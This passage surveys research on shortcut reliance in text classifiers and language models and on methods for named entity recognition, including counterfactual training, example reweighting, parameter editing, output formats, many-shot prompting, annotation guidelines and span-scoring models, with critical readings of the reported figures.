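A fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large averaged 95.4%. The prompt did slightly better with similar examples, but a fine-tuned RoBERTa had selected them, as in the ChatGPT paper. A weighted vote over several runs raised the average to 96.4%.

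Clues contributed more to accuracy than reasoning did. Leaving the clues out of the demonstrations lowered accuracy from 96.8% to 95.5% on SST-2, a set of film reviews, and from 98.3% to 95.3% on R8, a set of news stories. Leaving out the reasoning lowered it to 95.7% on SST-2 and 97.8% on R8. Among the types of clue, keywords and phrases mattered most, though on SST-2 the other types mattered almost as much. When the prompt no longer asked for keywords and phrases, accuracy fell to 96.2% on SST-2 and 96.9% on R8.

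These results show that keywords are useful evidence on these benchmarks, as one would expect if most reviews containing "clever" are positive. They don't show what happens when a keyword suggests the wrong label.

Some of the published examples suggest that listing keywords can encourage overfocus. In one demonstration, a review labeled "positive" says a director "films it more as a shocking history lesson than as drama". GPT-3's explanation counts "more", "shocking" and "drama" as positive words. In another, about the sale of a company, the explanation includes the name of the news agency Reuter among the evidence for the topic "acquisitions". All the stories in that collection come from Reuters, so the agency's name is no evidence of the topic. Because GPT-3 already had the right label when it wrote these explanations, it could justify the label with any word in the text. The explanations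 then serve as examples to follow in the demonstrations.

The same problem appears with the input "press the delete key", which GPT-3 had to classify as a positive or negative film review. Asked only for a label, it answered "neutral", and when it reasoned first, it replied that the text showed no sentiment. With the clue prompt, it listed "delete key" as a clue, reasoned that deleting means removing something, and answered "negative". That is probably the right label, because a critic who writes this about a film is unlikely to be recommending it. But GPT-3 based its answer on the associations of a word rather than on what a critic would mean.

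However, GPT-3 with the clue prompt depended less on the quirks of one dataset than RoBERTa did. When its demonstrations came from Yelp instead of SST-2, its accuracy on SST-2 fell only from 96.8% to 96.3%. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 96.0% to 88.8% when its training data changed in the same way. Sun, Li and colleagues didn't run this test on GPT-3 without the clue list, so the advantage may come from GPT-3 itself.

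### Training on counterfactual examples

A counterfactual example is a copy of a training example with a small edit that changes the correct label. If the edit leaves the keyword in place, a model can't get both examples right by relying on the keyword.

*Pioneer Agent* (2026) describes a case where such data would help. A small classifier sorted users' requests into 30 intents. Its errors included 40 questions about flight status, 39 of which it labeled as a general "time" intent, and 26 about the wait for a replacement bank card, 23 of which it gave the same label. This was apparently because both kinds of question begin with "how long". The remedy included pairs of contrasting examples.

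*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, 2025) measured the effect of counterfactual data on natural language inference, using the SNLI dataset, whose premises describe photographs. As in MNLI, the label can often be predicted from the hypothesis alone. A model given only the hypotheses labeled 61.6% of them correctly, and all 1,784 training hypotheses that contain "nobody is" are contradictions.

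The method has four steps:

1. Score every pair of adjacent words by how strongly and how often it goes with one label, and select the highest-scoring pairs.
2. Take training examples that contain these word pairs, and have GPT-5 mini edit the premise so that the right label changes. The hypothesis stays the same.
3. Have GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash check each edit, and discard it unless the judges all agree.
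4. Continue training the model on the originals and their edited copies, mixed with an equal number of ordinary examples.

In one edited copy, two boys are jumping on a trampoline inside, so the hypothesis "The boys are outside" changes from an entailment to a contradiction. Step 4 includes ordinary examples because a model trained only on the edited set can forget what it had learned from the rest. Each round of training uses a new random sample of these ordinary examples.

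The main measure was consistency, the share of pairs in which the model labels both the original and the edited copy correctly. It measures dependence directly because a model that used only the hypothesis would give both the same label and score zero. Consistency rose from 63.5% to 81.0%, while accuracy on ordinary SNLI data fell from 89.4% to 88.4%. Some loss is to be expected because the phrase "nobody is" always predicts the correct label in ordinary data.

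The test has two weaknesses. The 468 test pairs came from the same editing process as the training pairs, so the model may have learned to handle GPT-5 mini's edits in particular. The model was also a small encoder, ELECTRA-Small, rather than a large language model. Song and colleagues noted in 2024 that researchers rarely retrain large language models to rely less on shortcuts, because doing so is expensive and can make the models lose other skills.

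### Giving shortcut examples less weight

Another approach keeps the training data unchanged but reduces the influence of examples that teach the shortcut. The method of Cao and colleagues, called SART, identifies these examples by their gradients. An example's gradient describes how training on it would change the model's parameters. SART looks for two signs:

- The example's gradient has a low similarity, A, to the average gradient on a separate validation set in which the shortcut doesn't determine the answer.
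- A large share, R, of the gradient comes from the final answer and not from the reasoning before it.

With the settings that worked best, the score S and the weight of an example are

S = max(0, 0.3 − A) + max(0, R − 0.5)

weight = e^(−3S)

An example with A = 0.1 and R = 0.7 has a score of 0.4, so it counts 30% as much as an example with a score of zero. SART also alters the gradients of suspicious examples, a step called gradient surgery.

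Cao and colleagues tested SART on three artificial tasks with a model of 3.2 million parameters, about a thousandth the size of a small language model today. In one task, the model must decide whether two numbers add up to at least 10, and the shortcut is to check whether the first number is at least 5. 70% of the training examples followed the shortcut and 30% followed the true rule. The table shows averages over the three tasks.

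| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy where the shortcut is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.8% | 19.4% |
| Weights only | 75.2% | 40.1% |
| Gradient surgery only | 73.5% | 40.5% |
| Both | 92.5% | 87.9% |
| Removing examples the model finds easy | 74.7% | 54.6% |

Weights alone reduced reliance on the shortcut less than the much simpler method in the last row, which drops examples the model already answers with more than 90% confidence.

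Accuracy rises in the first column, which Cao and colleagues describe as accuracy on examples where the shortcut gives the right answer, but the figures look more like accuracy on all examples. On the addition task, the ordinary model got only 3.2% right where the shortcut was wrong, so it was evidently following the shortcut and should have got nearly everything right where the shortcut worked. Its reported accuracy was 77.6%. If the column does cover all examples, the table doesn't show whether SART reduced accuracy where the shortcut worked.

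It is also unclear how well SART would transfer to labelling. If a model outputs only a label, with no reasoning before it, the whole gradient comes from the answer, so R is 1 for every example and can't identify the suspicious ones. The other sign needs a validation set without the shortcut, and building one usually requires knowing what the shortcut is.

### Removing a shortcut after training

Retraining a model is often impractical. *Trajectory-Guided Steering* (2026) notes that training remedies often also need labels for the shortcut. Its method corrects a clinical classifier's predictions while the classifier runs.

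Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, instead edit an already fine-tuned model, using no labels or new data. They subtract the original parameters from the fine-tuned ones to isolate what fine-tuning changed. They then use singular value decomposition, a standard technique, to split these changes into components ordered from largest to smallest. They keep the largest components, delete the rest, and add the result back to the original model. The idea is that the larger components hold most of what the model learned about the task, while its response to the shortcut depends on the smaller ones.

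Sun and Troitskii tested three instruction-tuned models on four classification benchmarks. The best result was on CivilComments, a collection of online comments, where the edit shrank the performance gap caused by the shortcut by up to five times and lowered accuracy by less than 2 points. Neither deleting other components nor limiting the size of the changes during fine-tuning explained the effect. When the fine-tuning data contained nothing to learn but a shortcut, the edit returned the model to roughly its original behaviour. They call the evidence preliminary. The method can remove only shortcuts learned in fine-tuning, so it can't reduce the reliance on keywords that a prompted model such as ChatGPT acquired in its original training.

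## Do output formats, definitions and training keep answers tied to the text?

With a good output format, a model rarely returns text that isn't in the input, and a model that scores spans of the input can't return such text. Both can still choose the wrong part of the input. To reduce that error, a developer has to give the system more information about what the annotators count as an item, through examples, written definitions or training.

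### Copying the sentence and marking the names

The cheapest change affects only the form of the answer. In *GPT-NER*, the model copies the sentence and puts symbols around each entity. When the prompt asks for locations in "Columbus is a city", the model should write:

`@@Columbus## is a city`

If there is nothing to mark, the right answer is an unchanged copy, so the format needs no separate escape value.

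Wang and colleagues compared this format with two others by having GPT-3 label 100 sentences from CoNLL 2003, with 32 demonstrations in each prompt. Copy-and-mark scored an F1 of 92.68. Writing one tag per word scored 29.75, and listing each entity with its starting position scored 38.73, partly because GPT-3 confused word positions with character positions. The 100 sentences were probably easier than average, since copy-and-mark scored only 84.36 on the full test set with demonstrations chosen the same way. But this doesn't explain the gaps between the formats, because all three were tested on the same sentences.

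Each prompt covers one entity type, which turns a choice among types into a series of yes-or-no decisions. The model doesn't have to write the name of a type, so it has little opportunity to make one up. But each sentence needs one query per type, and many of those queries are for types the sentence doesn't contain. Wang and colleagues chose this design because descriptions and examples for every type would not fit within GPT-3's 4,096-token limit.

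Copying can also introduce errors. Ding, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Negative Instances for Generative Named Entity Recognition*, trained models to repeat a sentence with a tag after every word. The models sometimes skipped, added or changed words. One model corrected "manattan" to "manhattan", and another wrote "bront" for "brontë" because its vocabulary lacked the original word. A simple search of the input would flag both as invented.

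The team's software therefore aligns the copy with the original. It finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both in the same order, and transfers the tags from the copy. It also converts the original words into the spelling the model can produce, so that "brontë" matches "bront". Software can repair many copying errors, but they are a minor problem, since removing these steps lowered F1 only from 63.47 to 62.31 for a model with 780 million parameters and from 66.07 to 65.77 for one with 7 billion.

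### Five formats after fine-tuning

Zhan and colleagues tested whether the format still matters after a model has learned the task from thousands of annotated sentences. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of five formats. The table shows the average F1 over the eight models, first for two datasets with flat annotation, then for two with nested annotation.

| Format | Answer for "Columbus is a city" | Flat | Nested |
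|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets in the sentence | `[Columbus LOC] is a city` | 91.9 | 82.9 |
| XML tags in the sentence | `<LOC>Columbus</LOC> is a city` | 91.7 | 82.7 |
| JSON, grouped by type | LOC: "Columbus" | 90.8 | 81.7 |
| JSON, with occurrence number | "Columbus", LOC, first occurrence | 91.2 | 80.1 |
| JSON, with character positions | "Columbus", LOC, from 0 to 8 | 53.9 | 34.5 |

The first four formats differ by about 1 point on flat annotation and 3 on nested annotation. The last format fails because the models can't count characters reliably. When Zhan and colleagues ignored the positions and compared only the text and type, the average F1 on CoNLL 2003 rose from 61.6 to 92.4. In the two models they examined more closely, 81 to 90% of the wrong positions were off by at most three characters.

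A developer who needs positions should therefore ask the model for the text and use software to find it in the input. If the same string occurs twice, the model can add an occurrence number or mark the string in place.

### Non-entities in the output of a fine-tuned model

Fine-tuning stopped LLaMA3.1-8B, the model that Zhan and colleagues examined most closely, from making up text, but the model still marked text that the annotators had left unmarked. They compared its errors when using the bracket format with those of BERT-MRC, an encoder-based system that treats entity recognition as finding the answer to a question in the text.

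| Error on CoNLL 2003 | LLaMA3.1-8B | BERT-MRC |
|---|---|---|
| Marked text that is not an entity | 25.2% | 11.1% |
| Right span, wrong type | 38.2% | 29.0% |
| Wrong boundaries | 22.9% | 14.4% |
| Entity missed | 13.7% | 45.5% |
| String absent from the sentence | 0% | 0% |

Zhan and colleagues conclude that LLaMA is more prone to over-extraction. But the table gives each type of error only as a share of that system's errors, and LLaMA made fewer errors overall. Its published precision and recall imply that it marked about 19 non-entities for every 1,000 names in the gold annotation. The estimate for BERT-MRC is 11 based on its F1, or 16 based on its precision and recall, because its published scores are inconsistent. LLaMA therefore seems to mark non-entities more often, but by less than the shares suggest.

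Some of these marks are also debatable. In the published example, a rugby player has a contract to play for New South Wales "in the Super 12 next year". LLaMA labels "Super 12" as miscellaneous, while the gold annotation leaves it unlabeled. Super 12 was a rugby competition, and the prompt's definition of "miscellaneous" includes events, so LLaMA's label follows the instructions.

### Hundreds of examples in the prompt

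Newer models don't have the 4,096-token limit that Sun and colleagues blamed in 2023. In *Scaling Performance and Low-Resource Annotation with Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2026) gave seven models without this limit up to 500 annotated sentences in the prompt and had them mark entities with XML tags. The experiments date from early 2025, so newer models have since replaced all seven.

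The table shows F1 for GPT-4o with randomly chosen examples on news (CoNLL 2003), social media posts (WNUT 2017), and queries about films and restaurants. The last row gives F1 for a BERT tagger that the team fine-tuned on each full training set.

| Examples in the prompt | News | Social media | Films | Restaurants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.5 | 47.9 | 59.3 | 58.1 |
| 5 | 76.3 | 52.3 | 63.8 | 66.7 |
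| 100 | 87.4 | 54.8 | 65.9 | 72.3 |
| 500 | 88.8 | 57.5 | 72.1 | 79.4 |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 87.9 | 50.3 | 61.2 | 78.8 |

The examples reduced over-labelling as well as misses. On the social media posts, GPT-4o's precision rose from 39.4% with no examples to 53.3% with 500, while recall hardly changed (61.0% to 62.5%). For every 1,000 gold names, wrong outputs fell from about 940 to 550, which was still nearly half of what the model returned. The answer format stayed the same, so the examples must have taught the model something about which words to leave unmarked.

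Choosing examples similar to each input worked better than choosing them at random, especially when there were few examples. With five examples, GPT-4o's F1 on restaurant queries was 73.0 for similar examples and 66.7 for random ones. With 500, the scores were almost equal, at 79.6 and 79.4. Choosing similar examples requires a large annotated collection to search, while random selection requires only the sentences that go into the prompt.

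Zhang and colleagues conclude that prompting with hundreds of examples can match or surpass fully trained BERT taggers. On news, this depends on a weak baseline. The best prompted result on CoNLL 2003 was 91.1, from GPT-4o with similar examples. That beats the 87.9 Zhang and colleagues got from BERT, but Zhan and colleagues list 91.7 for a BERT tagger and got 93.85 by fine-tuning LLaMA3.1-8B.

The test samples also seem to have been small. With random examples, each of GPT-4o's recall figures on CoNLL 2003 equals a whole number of names divided by 462, and a test set of 3,453 sentences would contain far more names than that. A difference of a point or two between GPT-4o and BERT is well within the sampling error for 462 names.

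Smaller models also improved greatly as examples were added, but their final scores were lower. On CoNLL 2003, LLaMA3.1-8B rose from 44.0 with no examples to 79.6 with 500 random ones, still about 14 points below its score after fine-tuning. For a model of this size, training on the data works better than including part of it in the prompt.

### Correcting one kind of error at a time

Zhang and colleagues also tested self-correction on CrossNER, a benchmark of Wikipedia sentences about AI, literature, music, politics and science. They first gave the model a general instruction to check its answer and fix any errors. The model then deleted correct entities and changed correct types, apparently because the prompt implied that the answer contained mistakes. The researchers report a noticeable drop in recall but give no figures.

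They next gave the model ten examples of answers paired with their corrected versions. Six of the original answers contained errors, and four were already correct. In a third version, they used three separate prompts to remove wrong entities, add missing ones and correct entity types. Each prompt's examples contained only the kind of error it was meant to fix.

| Method | Average F1 on CrossNER |
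|---|---|
| No examples | 62.18 |
| 100 examples | 79.44 |
| 100 examples, then one correction prompt | 80.50 |
| 100 examples, then three correction prompts | 81.85 |

The three prompts added 2.4 points, compared with 0.8 to 1.5 for the yes-or-no check in *GPT-NER* on CoNLL 2003. The gain was probably larger in part because the three prompts can also add missing entities and change types. Zhang and colleagues report only F1 for this test, which doesn't show how much of the gain came from removing wrong entities. The 100 examples had added 17 points before any correction.

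The prompt for wrong entities targets an error that Zhang and colleagues noticed in models of all sizes. The models often marked capitalised phrases such as "Table 1", "Section 3" and "The University" as names. Capital letters are a useful clue in English, and the models apparently relied on them too much. However, Zhang and colleagues didn't count these errors or test whether lower-case versions would change the answer.

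### Training on annotation guidelines

Examples don't always show what a category includes. In "He lives in Chicago", the pronoun "He" is a person entity under the rules of ACE 2005 but not under those of CoNLL 2003. A model given only the label "person" can't determine which rule applies. *GoLLIE* (Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2023) therefore trained a model to use the guidelines written for human annotators.

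GoLLIE is a version of Code-LLaMA, a language model for programming. Its prompt presents each label as a piece of Python code with a definition and a few typical answers. A simplified definition for film queries might look like this:

```
class Trailer(Entity):
    """A short promotional video or preview of a film."""
    span: str  # Such as: "trailer", "teaser"
```

To keep the model from learning to ignore the definitions and rely on familiar label names, the researchers varied the prompts during training. They shuffled and reworded the definitions, and sometimes replaced a label's name with a placeholder such as "LABEL_1". They also removed random labels from both the prompt and the correct answer, which teaches the model to leave out entities whose type the prompt doesn't define.

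On datasets that were not part of its training, GoLLIE with 7 billion parameters averaged an F1 of 55.3, compared with 42.3 for the same model trained without guidelines. With definitions but no typical answers, F1 fell to 49.9. On the datasets used in training, the guidelines made almost no difference (73.0 with them and 73.3 without), presumably because the model had already learned the rules from the annotated sentences.

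Zhan and colleagues found something similar when they replaced label names such as "LOC" with arbitrary letters and fine-tuned their eight models again. The average F1 on CoNLL 2003 fell by 0.17 points when the prompt explained the letters and rose by 0.01 when it didn't. Definitions therefore help most when a developer has little or no annotated data for the task.

The benefit varied greatly between labels, depending on how clear the definition was and whether the annotation followed it:

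| Label (dataset) | F1 without guidelines | F1 with guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Trailer (film queries) | 0.0 | 76.4 |
| Task (AI) | 2.7 | 63.9 |
| Political party (politics) | 11.2 | 34.9 |
| Scientist (science) | 2.1 | 5.8 |
| Miscellaneous (AI) | 1.1 | 5.2 |
| Time (MultiNERD) | 1.4 | 3.5 |

The labels "trailer" and "task" each have several meanings, and a definition specifies which one applies. "Miscellaneous" covers whatever the other labels leave out, so its definition gives the model little information about what to label. For "time", the model correctly followed a guideline that includes years, but the MultiNERD annotators hadn't marked years.

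The results for political parties and scientists show how training can keep a model from following a definition. GoLLIE often labelled parties as organisations because its training data did, and it labelled many scientists as persons. Sainz and colleagues point out that "person" isn't strictly wrong, since every scientist is a person.

GoLLIE rarely used labels that the prompt hadn't defined. On MultiNERD, this happened in about 51 of 67,142 predictions, and the rate stayed below 1% on every new dataset. Software can delete such labels without any training, so the higher F1 is more important. It shows that the model also became better at choosing among the permitted labels. Sainz and colleagues don't report how often GoLLIE marked something in sentences that contain nothing to mark.

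### Training on the words that are not entities

Many models learn entity recognition from answers that list only the entities. For the sentence "John explored Tokyo, sampling its famed sushi, and flew back to New York", such an answer gives the person and the two places. Ding and colleagues suspected that models also need practice labelling the other words, as taggers do. Their method, GNER, trains a model to write a tag for every word, including "O" for words outside any entity.

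They first tested the idea by training a model with 780 million parameters on 10,000 texts and evaluating it on CrossNER, which was not in the training data. With only the entities in the answer, F1 was 59.0. Adding one word of context on each side of an entity raised it to 60.3, and including the whole sentence raised it to 61.0. When every word also had a tag showing where each entity began, F1 reached 61.8.

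The published error counts don't show whether this reduces over-labelling, though it looks like a direct remedy. The counts cover missed entities and entities with the wrong type or boundaries, but not ordinary words that the model marks as entities. Most of the improvement was in wrong types, which fell from 16.7 to 14.4 on the scale used there. Ding and colleagues say that precision and recall both improved, but don't give the figures.

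GNER also addresses null instances more directly. Its training prompts include entity types that don't occur in the sentence, so the model learns that it needn't use every type listed. Ding and colleagues took this technique from an earlier system, UniversalNER, and did not measure its separate effect.

They also suggest that training on whole sentences made the model rely more on context. When they put ambiguous words such as "Jordan", "Amazon" and "Mercury" after "flew to", the model labelled them correctly every time. This was an informal check with no published counts, and the model could have passed it by labelling whatever follows "flew to" as a location, without understanding the sentence. A sentence such as "She flew to Jordan's defence" would be a better test, because "flew to" suggests the wrong label there.

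A later system, B2NER (2025), learns a common set of entity types from many datasets. Zhang and colleagues list its average F1 on CrossNER as 66.2. Ding and colleagues' own figures for the 7-billion-parameter GNER average 69.3 on the same five subjects, but the two teams may have prepared the data differently.

### Scoring spans of the input

The most fundamental change is to stop generating text. GLiNER, introduced in 2023, uses an encoder to compute vectors for spans of the input and for the names of the requested entity types, then scores how well each span matches each type. "He lives in Chicago" has ten possible spans, from single words to the whole sentence. If the user asks for persons and locations, the program scores 20 combinations and returns those with high enough scores.

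GLiNER can only answer with a piece of the input and a type that the user requested, so it cannot make copying errors or invent names or types. If no combination of text and type scores high enough, the answer is empty, without the need for a special value. Unlike an ordinary tagger, GLiNER accepts new entity types without new training. But it can still choose the wrong type, for example by giving "Hendrix" a high score as a location.

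Ding and colleagues compared GLiNER with several generative models on the five CrossNER subjects and two sets of queries, one about films and one about restaurants. None of the specialised systems had trained on these seven datasets.

| System | Parameters | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | not published | 47.5 |
| UniversalNER | 7 billion | 53.4 |
| GoLLIE | 7 billion | 59.9 |
| GLiNER | 300 million | 63.2 |
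| GNER | 780 million | 63.5 |
| GNER | 7 billion | 66.1 |
| GNER | 11 billion | 69.1 |

GLiNER did better than a version of GoLLIE more than 20 times its size. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scoring spans, because the systems also had different training data. GoLLIE was trained mostly on news and biomedical texts, while GNER was trained on texts in which ChatGPT had labelled about 13,000 entity types. UniversalNER and the 7-billion-parameter version of GNER are easier to compare, since they share the same base model and training texts. UniversalNER extracts one entity type at a time. GNER extracts all types in one pass, scored 12.7 points higher and was 2.5 times as fast.

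More recent models have narrowed or reversed GLiNER's lead over prompting. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a newer version of GLiNER on 100 annotated sentences per CrossNER subject, and it averaged 77.2. A large language model with 100 examples in its prompt averaged 79.4. GLiNER scored about 2 points lower, but it is small enough to run with little compute and doesn't need to process a long prompt for every sentence.

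Restricting answers to the input also rules out some useful ones. A span-scoring model can't replace "the Group" with the company's name, or return the standard name of an attack technique that a report only describes. It also can't supply a medical code without a second step, such as retrieving the code from a list.

### Using a large model to train a tagger

A developer can combine the two approaches by having a large model annotate texts and then training a small tagger on those annotations. Zhang and colleagues gave 100 human-annotated sentences per CrossNER subject to DeepSeek-V3 as examples and had it label 2,000 more. A BERT tagger trained on those labels averaged 83.0. When they used the three correction prompts to improve the least certain half of the labels before training, the tagger reached 84.8, about 3 points more than a large model prompted directly with the same kind of correction.

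The tagger can't return text that isn't in the input. Once the large model has labelled the training data, it is no longer needed. Zhang and colleagues put the cost of labelling 100 sentences about AI at $42.85 for people and $0.41 for the language model. In their tests, results still improved when the number of machine-labelled sentences rose from 1,000 to 2,000, but the gains levelled off after about 2,500.

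The quality of the labels limits what the tagger can learn. If the large model consistently applies a category wrongly, the tagger will probably learn the same mistake, and more labels from the same model won't correct it. In the tests on AI and literature, taggers trained on labels from GPT-4o did best, and those trained on labels from Qwen2.5-7B did much worse.
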